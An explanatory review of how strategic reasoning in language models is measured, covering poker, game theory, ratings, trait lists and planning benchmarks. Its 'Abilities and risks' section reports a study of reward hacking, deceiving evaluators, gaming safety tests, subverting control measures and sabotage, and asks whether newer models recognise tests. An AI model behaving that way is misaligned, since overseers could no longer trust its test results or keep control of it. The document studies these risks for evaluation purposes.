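# Strategic reasoning traits in large language models: planning, theory of mind, deception, adversarial thinking and how they are measured

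## What strategic reasoning is, and what makes part of it a trait

Strategic reasoning means choosing actions when the result also depends on what other agents choose. Auction bidders, negotiators and card players all do it. Researchers now study it in large language models (LLMs) because developers have begun trying them out as traders, sellers and negotiators. Most studies have a model play games against other models or fixed programs, and then score the result.

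Some definitions of strategic reasoning include more assumptions than others. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, define it as choosing the best course of action by predicting and adapting to the actions of others. In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (2025), theory of mind (attributing beliefs, knowledge and goals to others) is the foundation for calculating the best decision. Both definitions include the assumption that good play depends on predicting the other players. A wider definition without this assumption suits researchers who want to find out what good play consists of. They therefore divide it into parts such as planning, theory of mind, deception and cooperation, and treat each part as a trait, a property of the model that should show up consistently across different tasks.

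### One bet, five explanations

Kuhn poker, a card game included in *GTBench* (2024) and many later benchmarks, shows why traits are hard to test. The deck holds a King, a Queen and a Jack. Two players each put one chip into the pot and receive one card; the remaining card stays face down. A player may bet one more chip or check (pass without betting). A player facing a bet must either call by adding a chip or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

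Suppose a model holds the Jack, the worst card in the deck, and bets. The opponent folds the Queen, and the model takes the pot. The bet could have come from planning, if the model worked out that a Jack always loses when the cards are shown and so could win only if the opponent folded. It could have come from reading the opponent as someone with a middling card who would fear the King. It could have been a deliberate bluff, meant to make the opponent believe the model held the King. The model might have noticed that this opponent had folded to nearly every earlier bet and exploited the habit. Or it might simply bet every time, whatever card it holds.

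We cannot distinguish these explanations by their payoffs. Checking with a Jack loses one chip. Betting wins one chip if the opponent folds and loses two if the opponent calls. If the opponent folds a fraction *f* of the time, betting yields 3*f* − 2 chips on average, which is better than a certain loss of one chip whenever *f* is above one third. An opponent with the King has no reason to fold, and when the model holds the Jack, the opponent is equally likely to hold the King or the Queen. Betting is therefore better against anyone who folds the Queen more than two-thirds of the time. Against such an opponent, the careful planner and the player who always bets make the same correct move and get the same payoff.

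Testing the model on more hands helps show why it bets, if the tester changes one thing at a time. A player who always bets will still bet when dealt different cards. A player who bets to exploit folding should stop after seeing a few calls from an opponent who never folds. An extra betting round should change a planner's choice. A deliberate bluff is the hardest to identify, because a player who ignores the opponent's beliefs would choose the same bet from the payoffs alone.

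*Skill Issue* (2026) reports a check of this kind on small models, giving betting rates for each card and prompt language. Gemma's play with clearly weak and clearly strong cards varied little between languages, so it was not betting blindly. With the Queen, however, its betting rate ranged from 41.6% in Malay to 63.3% in Hebrew, although the prompt's language does not affect the game. Another small model, Ministral, folded the unbeatable King to a bet in 10.4% to 23.7% of cases, depending on the language.

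Asking the model for its reasons does not settle the matter either, because even a sensible explanation is weak evidence that those reasons produced the move. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a hand in a larger poker game in which the small model Qwen2.5-3B wrote that its three and ten were weak and that folding was best, then raised. The researchers had another LLM grade how well actions followed from written reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 2. Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.53 to 1.60, and the stronger o4-mini scored 1.85 to 1.88. They sampled 20 reasoning texts per model, from models of 2024 and 2025, and the mismatch was already small in the better ones.

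### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

A payoff is what a player gets from an outcome, in chips, points or money. Private information is what one player knows and another does not, such as the card in their hand. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) included the table below in a prompt to models playing a repeated two-player game. Each cell lists the model's payoff first and the other player's second.

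| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses A | 4.2, 6.5 | 4.4, 8.9 |
| Model chooses B | 9.6, 3.8 | 7.9, 5.3 |

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given what the other players do. Here the model's best response is B in both columns, since 9.6 is more than 4.2 and 7.9 is more than 4.4. The other player also does better with B in either row. When both choose B, neither gains by switching alone, so the pair of choices is an equilibrium.

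Kuhn poker is a zero-sum game because every chip one player wins, the other loses. The game in the table is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree. The two players want different cells, but if the model chooses A, both are better off when the other player chooses B.

Best response and equilibrium are different standards for judging play, and a benchmark's designers have to choose one. In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium play protects a player against any opponent. In poker it involves some bluffing, and *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2022) describes bluffs and traps in the equilibria of a three-player version of Kuhn poker. But equilibrium play does not fully exploit a weak opponent. Against someone who folds every Queen, the best response is to bet every Jack, the lowest card, and that play would lose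 points on a test that rewards closeness to equilibrium.

A model that prefers the letter B would play the game in this table perfectly without reading the payoffs, so testers could mistake that preference for strategic reasoning. Sobotka and colleagues found that models consistently preferred particular action letters, which explained part of the poor play they saw. They also trained simple classifiers to extract from a model's internal state what it had inferred about the hidden parts of the game. In about 95% of games, acting optimally on that information would have earned more than the model's actual play, so the weakness there was in using beliefs to choose moves.

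Kader and Lee instead found the weak point in predicting what other players would choose. In one of their games, eleven players each name a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. All six models they tested chose correctly when told what the others had picked. When they weren't told, the models built for step-by-step reasoning went at least one to two levels deeper on average in "I think that they think" than the ordinary ones. The two studies used different games and models, so they do not contradict each other, but both give some reason to score prediction and response separately.

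### How match results become a rating

Many benchmarks reduce a model's results to one strength score. The usual basis is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player *i* a positive strength *π* and sets the chance of a win at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}, \qquad \pi_i = 10^{R_i/400}.$$

The second equation expresses strength on the Elo scale used in chess, where *R* is the rating. If two models are rated 1550 and 1500, the ratio of their strengths is 10 to the power 50/400, or about 1.33, so the higher-rated model should win 1.33/2.33 of their games, or about 57%. The Elo system itself updates ratings after each match, so the order of play can affect them, while a Bradley-Terry fit uses all matches at once. TrueSkill, a third system, also estimates the uncertainty of each rating.

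Small differences between models take many games to confirm. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) use a bound to calculate that detecting a 50-point difference between two models from their win rate alone takes at least 356 games. Each pair of models in their study played 10 to 18 times per type of game, and they relied on pooling results across pairs.

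A model's rating also depends on what is counted. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve models through more than 40,000 matches of computer-generated betting games and rated them by chips won. Refitting the ratings on wins alone changed the order noticeably (a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order). The two measures can differ because a player can win many small pots and lose a few very large ones. Any rating also depends on the pool of opponents, so a model that always bets will look like a good strategist if its opponents fold too easily.

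### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Always betting is a tendency, and working out when a bet pays is an ability. Researchers call the tendency a propensity and the ability a capability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For a capability they use a standard curve from educational testing,

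$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where *θ* is the model's level, *b* the difficulty of the item, *a* the steepness of the curve and *σ* the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. More *θ* always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

with a constant *A* that brings the peak up to 1. The result is a hill. Success is likely only if the tendency lies between a lower limit *b<sub>l</sub>* and an upper limit *b<sub>u</sub>*, and both too little and too much of it do harm. One of their examples offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, and both a reckless chooser and a very cautious one will miss it.

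The best bluffing rate also depends on the opponent. A player should bet the Jack often against an opponent who folds most Queens, but never against one who always calls. The same tendency to bluff can therefore win one match and lose the next, and a tester who sees only wins and losses may mistake it for a skill that comes and goes.

To separate propensities from capabilities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote questions so easy that a wrong answer should reflect a propensity rather than an inability. They used prompts to raise or lower propensities such as risk aversion in six families of models. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and predictions improved when they combined propensities with capabilities. Because the prompts induced the propensities, the results are better evidence that the method detects induced changes than that unprompted models have stable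 propensities.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun studied a game closer to the weak-card case. Each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and may challenge the other's claim. Bluff rates ranged from 0.109 to 0.732 across models. A single bluffing tendency fitted to each model predicted choices not used in the fitting at least as well as every equilibrium-based account they tried. Habit is therefore a serious alternative to calculation as an explanation, although a steady bluff rate does not show how a model arrives at each bluff.

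### What a game demands and what a model has

A trait is a property of a model, as distinct from the demands of a task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate models' abilities and tasks' demands on the same scales, from 0 to 5 and above. One of their examples is the Sally-Anne story, a classic test of theory of mind that asks where Sally will look for a marble she left in a basket, after Anne has moved it while Sally was away. It might rate 4 on modelling other minds and 0 on quantitative reasoning. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is lower than the task demands. When the researchers rated common benchmarks this way, they found that many made demands their designers had never named.

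Shadarevian and colleagues do something similar for games, measuring each game's demands without using LLM results. They run simple automatic players through each game and record, for instance, how much the relative value of the available actions depends on who the opponent is. They then estimate how each model's winnings change as a demand rises. For example, Gemma-4-31b's winnings rose by 0.19 chips per game for each standard deviation increase in the demand to use private information. Of 60 such slopes, 11 were statistically significant.

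A game may not test a trait even when its demand for that trait has been measured well. Every match in that tournament was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals and no information about their opponents. They therefore had almost no chance to learn their opponents' habits, even though the outcome of a game can depend on them.

The score may also depend on the software around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM agent as a model plus a harness, the software that builds its prompts, stores information and calls tools. If the harness keeps a tally of the opponent's folds, it does part of the opponent modelling that a tester might credit to the model.

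### When two names stand for two traits

Planning and theory of mind are constructs, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains as theoretical quantities that cannot be measured directly the way height can. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) sets out several aspects of it. A test has face validity if it looks right at first sight, and content validity if its tasks cover all the important sides of the property. Criterion validity commonly means that scores agree with an accepted outside measure. Convergent validity means that scores agree with those of other tests of the same trait, and discriminant validity means that tests of two different traits do not simply give the same scores.

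Defining two traits separately does not show that they are separate in models. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats cooperativeness and competitiveness as separate constructs because an agent can be high on both, as in team games. This is plausible, but the agreement check reported in the paper tests how the questions were labelled and does not estimate any model's actual tendencies. It compares the range of tendencies each question was written for with the range a second LLM assigned to it. For 83.2% of questions, the two ranges were within one level of each other at both the lower and upper ends.

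Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, show that benchmark names can mislead. Across 53 models, rankings on benchmarks for differently named capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as rankings on benchmarks for the same named capability. In a subset of benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. The study excluded multi-turn tasks, including games played over several turns, but rankings on different card games could easily agree for a similar reason.

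For planning and theory of mind to count as two traits, researchers would need separate tests of each in at least two formats, such as a card game and a written negotiation. Models that plan well at cards should also plan well in negotiation. Scores on the two planning tests should correlate more strongly with each other than planning scores at cards correlate with theory-of-mind scores at cards; otherwise the trait may just be skill at cards. This pattern must hold after controlling for general ability, because stronger models tend to do better at everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their own analysis doesn't control for this. Adding a later round that changes the value of the current move should affect planning scores more than theory-of-mind scores, while changing what the opponent has seen should affect theory-of-mind scores more. Finally, some models should be good at one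 and poor at the other, and this difference should persist in new games.

All this requires testing many models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun first reported that their games captured more than general strategic competence, but later withdrew the claim. After they removed invalid responses, one of their key comparisons included only four models. With four models, even a perfect correlation has an 8.3% probability of arising by chance, above the usual 5% limit.

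## The trait lists researchers have proposed

Published lists differ in how many strategic traits they include, what the traits are called, and whether the items describe models or games. *MAgIC* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) scores seven abilities across five games. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) labels each of its text games with up to five of ten skills and averages a model's ratings by label. *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) extracts seven measures from multiplayer games in which models talk, predict each other's moves and then act. Pechon-Elkins and Chun use four axes, with one game for each. Shadarevian and colleagues describe their computer-generated betting games on five axes. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a competition with 944 submitted agents, used four games chosen because they make different demands on a player.

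Surveys divide the subject into broader categories. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *LLM as a Mastermind*, define strategic reasoning as understanding and predicting what adversaries will do, and adjusting one's own strategy. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists strategic reasoning, planning and robust decision-making as separate parts of "cognitive intelligence". *TMGBench* (2024) lists fields of use instead of traits: simulated societies, simulated economies, game theory and gaming.

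| List | Items | What the items describe | No separate item for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Judgement, reasoning, deception, self-awareness, cooperation, coordination, rationality | Mental faculties | Planning, resisting manipulation, adversarial thinking |
| Guertler and colleagues | Theory of mind, bluffing, persuasion, adaptability, planning, logical reasoning, spatial thinking, recognising patterns, remembering, estimating uncertainty | Mental faculties | Cooperation, resisting manipulation, adversarial thinking |
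| Pechon-Elkins and Chun | Modelling what others know, recursive reasoning, shared concepts, tracking relationships | Mental faculties | Planning, deception, adversarial thinking |
| Shadarevian and colleagues | State space, temporal contingency, opponent dependence, private information, precision | Demands of games | Cooperation, persuasion, resisting manipulation |
| *MINDGAMES* | Opponent modelling, trust and betrayal, collaborative inference, sustained deception | Demands of games | Planning, adversarial thinking |
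| Shoresh and colleagues | Theory of mind, transparency, influence, amenability, assertiveness, planning, learning | Observed behaviour | Deception, cooperation, adversarial thinking |
| Zhang and colleagues | Predicting adversaries, adjusting strategy | Mental faculties | Cooperation, deception |
| *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* | Strategic reasoning, planning, robust decision-making | Mental faculties | Cooperation and deception, within this group |

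Theory of mind appears on several lists, but its scope varies widely. Guertler and colleagues count it as one of ten skills and Shoresh and colleagues as one of seven measures, whereas Pechon-Elkins and Chun treat all four of their axes as parts of it. Xu and colleagues do not list it among their seven scores, but their reasoning score depends on guessing the other players' roles and what those players have guessed. This is closer to theory of mind than to what Guertler and colleagues call logical reasoning, which they test with sliding-tile puzzles that involve no other player. They also apply the theory-of-mind label to a single-player game of Guess Who.

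The lists also differ on adaptability. Xu and colleagues use it as a category that includes self-awareness and deception, while Guertler and colleagues treat it as a separate skill. The closest measure in Shoresh and colleagues is learning from earlier rounds. Bluffing and deception are more consistent across the lists, although Pechon-Elkins and Chun classify bluffing as part of recursive reasoning.

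None of the lists has a separate item for adversarial thinking (searching for weaknesses to exploit) or for resisting manipulation. The closest item to resisting manipulation is amenability, Shoresh and colleagues' term for how much other players' messages change a player's reasoning and actions. But a player could score high on amenability either by falling for a lie or by accepting a sensible proposal.

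### Faculties, demands and behaviour

How each list divides traits, shown in the table's third column, matters more than how it words them. Some researchers divide traits by mental faculty, taking a faculty named in psychology and looking for a game that seems to need it. Others divide them by what games demand of players, starting with the games and asking, for instance, whether players hide information or whether their interests agree. A third group records what players do, such as how often they predict a rival's move correctly, and treats each regularity as a possible trait.

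Shoresh and colleagues object that lists of faculties can be intuitive but lack a unifying principle and have an unclear relation to actual social performance. They therefore start from success in games and look for behaviour that accompanies it. The criticism has some merit, because Pechon-Elkins and Chun themselves call their four-way split an operational design choice and mention that coarser splits exist.

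But behavioural measures still need interpretation. Shoresh and colleagues score assertiveness from actions, such as the share of a common resource that a player takes. For planning and learning, they have another LLM rate a player's written reasoning from 0 to 3, but that reasoning may not be what produced the move. They also use the same predictions to score both theory of mind and transparency. If model A predicts model B correctly, A's theory-of-mind score and B's transparency score both rise, so A can score high because B is easy to predict.

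The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why a list of faculties can't be translated into a list of behaviours. Each player either cooperates or betrays. A player scores more by betraying in any single round, but everyone does worse if all betray. Xu and colleagues use the game to measure rationality, the *MINDGAMES* organisers use it to test trust-building and the detection of betrayal, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun use it to test how models track a relationship. If a model betrays in the third round, we can't tell from the move which faculty produced it, just as a bet with the Jack in Kuhn poker could come from planning or from habit. Knowing the faculty doesn't settle the behaviour either, because a player who reads others well might use that knowledge to cooperate or to betray.

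A model's performance under a given demand also does not directly measure the matching ability. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops among battlefields. The *MINDGAMES* organisers describe it as a test of opponent modelling, but it is a zero-sum game, so a player who mixes allocations in the equilibrium proportions is protected without modelling anyone. The slopes that Shadarevian and colleagues fit to their betting games are relative, because the strengths of the twelve models sum to zero in every game. A rising slope means that the model gains on its rivals as the demand grows, but it does not give the absolute level of the matching ability.

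### Seven scores and their formulas

Xu and colleagues gave a formula for every score, which makes their list unusually easy to check. Each tested model played against copies of GPT-4. Two of the games are social deduction games, in which some players hide their roles and the others try to identify them. In Chameleon, one player does not know the secret word that the others are giving clues about. In Undercover, one player has a different but related word, and players must work out their own role from the clues. Each model played 20 set-ups of each game on each side.

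The other three games had 21 set-ups each. In Cost Sharing, three airlines negotiate how to split an airport fee and must all agree. The Prisoner's Dilemma has three players and five rounds. Public Good also has five rounds, and its three players put points into a pot, which the game multiplies and shares equally. The table gives the formulas in words, with the lowest and highest results among the eight models.

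| Score | Formula | Lowest and highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Correct votes ÷ all votes, when playing the ordinary role | 42.5 (Cohere), 90.0 (o1) |
| Reasoning | Correct guesses about roles and about others' guesses ÷ all such guesses | 24.5 (GPT-3.5-turbo), 37.0 (GPT-4-turbo, Llama-2-70B) |
| Deception | Wins in the hidden role ÷ games in it, plus 0.25 × (wrong guesses of the secret word ÷ all guesses of it) | 25.0 (Claude 2), 77.5 (GPT-3.5-turbo) |
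| Self-awareness | 0.6 × share of own roles identified in Chameleon, plus the same share in Undercover | 25.9 (GPT-3.5-turbo), 73.0 (o1) |
| Cooperation | Cost Sharing games that end in agreement ÷ all such games | 42.9 (PaLM 2, Llama-2-70B), 85.7 (o1) |
| Coordination | Agreements the model proposed ÷ all agreements | 4.8 (Cohere, Llama-2-70B), 66.7 (o1) |
| Rationality | Share of rounds in which it betrays, plus share of rounds in which it pays in the least | 5.2 (Llama-2-70B), 78.1 (GPT-4-turbo) |

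OpenAI's o1 had the highest average win rate, 62.1%. Llama-2-70B had the lowest, 26.5%, although it tied for the best reasoning score. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is now only of historical interest.

The rationality formula counts betrayals and minimal contributions, so a model that cooperates in every round scores zero. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players get three points each per round if they all cooperate and one if they all betray. Over five rounds, three players who always betray would get perfect rationality scores but only five points each, compared with fifteen each if they had always cooperated.

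The formula has some justification, because the prompt states the number of rounds, and standard theory predicts betrayal throughout when players know which round is the last. But playing close to that equilibrium is not the same as earning the most points against actual opponents. With an added reasoning step, GPT-4 won 76.2% of its Prisoner's Dilemma games and averaged 10.6 points. GPT-3.5-turbo, with the same step, won 52.4% but averaged 11.6.

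The problem is worse in Public Good. With three players and a multiplier *m*, each point contributed returns *m*/3 to the player who contributed it. One sample game in the appendix has a multiplier of 3.5, so each point returns about 1.17. A player then earns the most by contributing everything, whatever the others do, but the formula still counts the smallest contribution as rational. Holding back helps a player finish first, because the other players also receive 1.17 from each point without giving anything up. The score therefore rewards beating the others, even when doing so lowers the player's own earnings. Such games may have been rare, because the paper elsewhere lists multipliers from 1 to 3.

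The published results don't show the conflict between cooperation and rationality. The two scores have a weak positive correlation of about 0.28 across the eight models. Xu and colleagues took the scores from different games. If they had measured cooperation as the share of cooperative rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperation score would have been the exact opposite of that game's contribution to rationality.

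The deception score has a different weakness. Deception means causing a false belief to serve a goal, but the formula mainly counts wins in the hidden role. An Undercover player who never realises that their word is different can describe it honestly, escape suspicion and raise the score. Every published value is a whole number divided by 40, the number of hidden-role games, which is what the formula would give if the term for wrong guesses added nothing.

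GPT-3.5-turbo had the highest deception score, yet in the one Undercover game that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, it gave plain clues to its own word, "hair cut", such as that it can be washed with shampoo. With the added reasoning step, it gave a misleading clue, but its deception score over all games fell from 77.5% to 62.5%. One game is weak evidence, but it suggests that the score may not reliably measure whether a model misleads.

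Coordination has a simpler problem, which is that the published scores do not follow the formula. GPT-4 scored 47.6%, or 10 out of 21, on both cooperation and coordination. Under the formula, a model that reached ten agreements and proposed all ten should score 100% on coordination. The published figures fit a division by all 21 games instead. If so, a model's coordination score can never exceed its cooperation score.

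To validate the seven scores, Xu and colleagues plot them on a radar chart and report that models with a larger enclosed area win more often. Much of this correlation follows from how the scores are calculated. The overall win rate is an average over seven roles, and wins in two of those roles make up most of the deception score. In Cost Sharing, the agreement rate is both the cooperation score and the win rate. Correct votes also help the ordinary players win, and betrayal and low contributions help a player finish first. A better check would compare the deception score with an independent count of misleading clues.

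The area also exaggerates differences, since it grows with the square of the scores. The plain average of the seven scores is 69.2 for o1 and 32.6 for Llama-2-70B, a ratio of about two, but the paper reports a gap of more than threefold. Studies of strategic behaviour have typically given plain models a scripted prompt, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*. Xu and colleagues also had models write down what each player probably believed before acting, and report an average improvement of 37%. That figure also measures area, so a 17% rise in every score would produce it. Win rates rose by an average of 6.57 percentage points.

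### Abilities and risks

In a hidden-role game, a convincing lie is a sign of skill. Safety researchers who list risks treat the same act as a warning. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, define their subject as behaviour by which a model serves its own objectives, possibly against its users' intentions. They divide it into seven categories and 20 subcategories:

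- reward hacking, or exploiting a badly specified objective
- deception of users or evaluators
- evaluation gaming, or manipulating one's performance in safety tests
- subversion of control measures
- sabotage of research
- influence operations, which here means slanting the information given to human decision-makers
- manipulation of successor systems

Deception is the only name this list shares with the seven abilities above. The two kinds of list also cover different things. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, trace deceptive behaviour to an incentive, a capability and a trigger in the situation. Capability lists cover only the capability, while tests for risky behaviour record actions that depend on all three. A low risk score can mean that a model is unable to deceive, has no inclination to, or was not in a situation that triggered deception.

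Kumarage and colleagues built a system called ESRRSim to produce tests in bulk. They paired the risks with six types of scenario, such as strategic games, ethical dilemmas and long-term planning, and wrote two or three templates by hand for each pair. One LLM writes a new scenario from a template without seeing earlier ones. A second checks it for realism and relevance, among other criteria, and rejects it if it is too similar to a stored scenario. A third turns the approved scenario into a prompt that never mentions testing and lets the model being tested choose its own action. A fourth writes two checklists of warning signs, one for the model's answer and one for its written reasoning.

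A separate LLM then marks each item as present or absent. The score for scenario *i* is the weighted share of items present,

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j c_{ij} w_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where *c* is 1 if the item is present and 0 if not, and *w* is its weight. A score above 0.3 counts as a detection. With twelve items of equal weight, four would be enough and three would not.

Across 1,052 scenarios and eleven openly available models, detection rates ranged from 14.45% for GLM-5 to 72.72% for Qwen3-235B. Influence operations were the most widespread category, with rates from 18.4% to 84.9%. Reward hacking ranged from 6.0% for GLM-5 to 70.7% for Qwen3-235B. Strategic games had the highest average rate of any scenario type, at 56.81%. Kumarage and colleagues see such games as natural opportunities for risky behaviour, but they also chose them because bluffing and hidden roles encourage misdirection, so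 some of the detections may be ordinary play.

The rates also depend on what the checklists count, which includes failures to mention possible harms as well as outright lies. Every item has a weight of at least 0.7, which is also the threshold for a "critical" violation. Each model's rate of critical violations therefore has to equal its rate of violations of any kind, even when the items are weak signs with innocent explanations. Kumarage and colleagues concluded from this match that the scenarios bring out serious behaviour. Two human experts rated a sample of 70 scenarios and gave them 2.34 out of 3 for creating real opportunities for risky behaviour, while a panel of LLMs that rated the whole set gave 2.92. The panel included Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was the main model that wrote the scenarios and one of the eleven models tested.

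Newer models did much better than older ones from the same developer. GLM-5's rate was 56 percentage points below that of GLM-4.7, and Qwen3.5-397B's was 41 points below that of Qwen3-235B. Better training could explain this, or newer models may recognise the tests and behave accordingly. As evidence for the second explanation, Kumarage and colleagues note that scenarios about whether a model notices it is being evaluated had the lowest average rate, 28.94%. This evidence is weak because those scenarios mainly target evaluation gaming and the subversion of controls, and subversion of controls had fairly low rates in general. To separate the explanations, researchers would need pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether they contain signs of a test.

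## Planning against other players

Planning means choosing an action by working out what may follow from it over later turns. In benchmarks, the word covers three different problems. In a fixed world, such as a sliding-tile puzzle, only the planner's actions change anything, and the planner looks for a sequence of them that reaches a goal. When dice or card draws affect the outcome, no sequence is certain to work, so the planner has to weigh each possible outcome by its probability. When an opponent can react, the outcome depends on what the opponent chooses after seeing the planner's move.

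### One tree, three right answers

Suppose that in a small game a player chooses A, B or C, and a second choice then decides how many points the player gets. The best first move can depend on who or what makes the second choice. The last three columns show what each first move is worth in each case.

| First move | Possible results | The player chooses | A coin decides | A hostile opponent chooses |
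|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 or 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 9 or 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 5 or 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

A is best for a player acting alone, B is best when a coin flip decides the next move, and C is best against the opponent. The last column comes from backward induction. The planner starts at the end of the game, works out what the last player to move would choose, replaces that choice with its result, then steps back one move and repeats. Here the opponent's reply would leave the player with 0 after A, 3 after B and 4 after C, so the player should choose C. A model that plans as if it were alone will choose A and get 0.

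Longer games work the same way, but the tree grows quickly. With about 35 legal moves per turn, as in chess, there are roughly 1.5 million sequences of four moves.

To use backward induction, the player also needs to know the opponent's payoffs. If the opponent would earn more by letting the player have the 10, A becomes the best move, and finding it depends partly on theory of mind. The method also assumes that the opponent chooses well. Against someone who replies at random, the player should choose B.

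### From puzzles to Diplomacy

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests planning in stages, starting with a fixed world and then adding other players. The first stage has 1,280 single-player tasks from 21 domains, written in PDDL, a formal language that states what each action requires and what it changes. In one domain, the model must restack blocks and may only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. The next stage uses tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess, in which an opponent reacts but nothing is hidden.

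In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, copies of the same model see each other's cards but not their own, and must play cards in the right order using a limited supply of hints. The highest level is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers fight over Europe and players negotiate before revealing their orders at the same time. No level tests planning for chance on its own, because Hanabi combines random draws with hidden cards and teammates.

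For the single-player tasks, Yao and colleagues report the share solved and a score called N-Step Look Ahead,

$$\frac{\sum_i C_i S_i}{N},$$

where *C* is 1 if the model solved task *i* and 0 if not, *S* is the number of steps the task requires, and *N* is the number of tasks. Despite its name, this does not measure how far ahead a model looked. Dividing it by the share solved gives the average length of the tasks a model could solve, which is about 27 steps for OpenAI's o1 and 7 for GPT-4o.

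The board game measures are the number of draws against a very strong program and the share of moves that were among the program's top three. Hanabi is scored out of 25. The Diplomacy measures are the number of successful orders and the number of supply centres (the territories that decide the game) held at the end, and another LLM labels the negotiation messages. The table shows six of the nine models that took all the tests below Diplomacy. Its last column gives results from a simplified version of Diplomacy with passive opponents.

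| Model | Formal tasks solved | Tic-tac-toe games drawn | Chess moves in top three | Hanabi score, 2 and 5 players | Simplified Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 58.6% | 70% | 45.9% | 16.4, 14.2 | Won in year 10 |
| o3-mini | 51.3% | 20% | 52.8% | 8.8, 8.0 | No win |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.3% | 10% | 47.8% | 6.0, 13.0 | No win |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.6% | 60% | 49.5% | 8.2, 8.4 | No win |
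| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 0% | 32.2% | 6.6, 4.6 | Won in year 16 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5.6% | 60% | 38.7% | 5.2, 6.0 | No win |

Every model lost every game of Connect Four and chess against the programs, even when the chess engine Stockfish played at its weakest setting. In Connect Four, 69.6% to 87.0% of the models' moves were among the top three, but a player choosing at random would reach at least 43% because the board has only seven columns.

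Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small models to play tic-tac-toe and corrected for this kind of luck. One model found the best move in 83.1% of positions with at most two legal moves and in 63.6% of those with five or more. Random play would have scored 76.0% and 39.2%, so the model was further above chance in the positions with more options.

Across the nine models, the share of formal tasks solved correlates at only about 0.1 with tic-tac-toe draws, but at about 0.77 with top-three chess moves. The chess figure is based on far more decisions. The tic-tac-toe rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten games per model. Still, the chess correlation may only mean that stronger models are better at both tasks, not that skill in a fixed world carries over to play against an opponent.

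### Where performance falls

Some failures on the formal tasks have little to do with looking far ahead. GPT-4o broke a constraint in 81.56% of its plans, for instance by using an action before its conditions were met. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke constraints in 28.59% of its plans, and another 44.77% followed the constraints but didn't reach the goal.

o1's accuracy fell as puzzles grew larger, and the drop tracked the total number of state-action combinations more closely than the number of actions available at each step. Yao and colleagues infer that future branches make planning harder for the model even when few moves are legal now. But larger puzzles often need longer plans, so plan length could also explain the result.

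Adding players had no consistent effect on models' scores in Hanabi. Going from two to five players lowered o1's score by about two points but more than doubled DeepSeek R1's. Yao and colleagues report that no model reached even the first quartile of scores from 54,977 human games.

In the simplified version of Diplomacy, each model played France against six powers that never moved or built anything. Winning takes 18 of the 34 supply centres. o1-preview won in 7 game years, a human in 8, o1 in 10 and GPT-4o in 16. Seven other models had not won after 20 years, including o3-mini, which had solved about half of the formal tasks, while GPT-4o had solved fewer than one in ten. Even when opponents don't react, a model's planning score depends heavily on the format of the test.

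In the full game without negotiation, o1 finished with fewer supply centres as the number of agents rose, mostly because it started with fewer. It controlled three powers in the two-agent game, two in the three-agent game and one in the four- and five-agent games. It therefore started with 10, 7, 4 and 3 centres respectively and finished with 27, 20, 17 and 15, gaining 17, 13, 13 and 12. Yao and colleagues, however, take such declines as a sign that models struggle as the number of players grows.

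Negotiation reduced o1's totals to 15, 10, 10 and 4, while GPT-4o's rose in three of the four settings. Yao and colleagues suggest that social interaction disrupts o1's planning. But in the four-agent game, 85% of o1's move orders succeeded with negotiation, compared with 70% without it. o1's rivals may have used the talks to unite against it as the strongest player, although this can't explain the two-agent game, where it had only one rival. The paper describes only one game with negotiation and one without for each setting, so the differences could also be due to luck.

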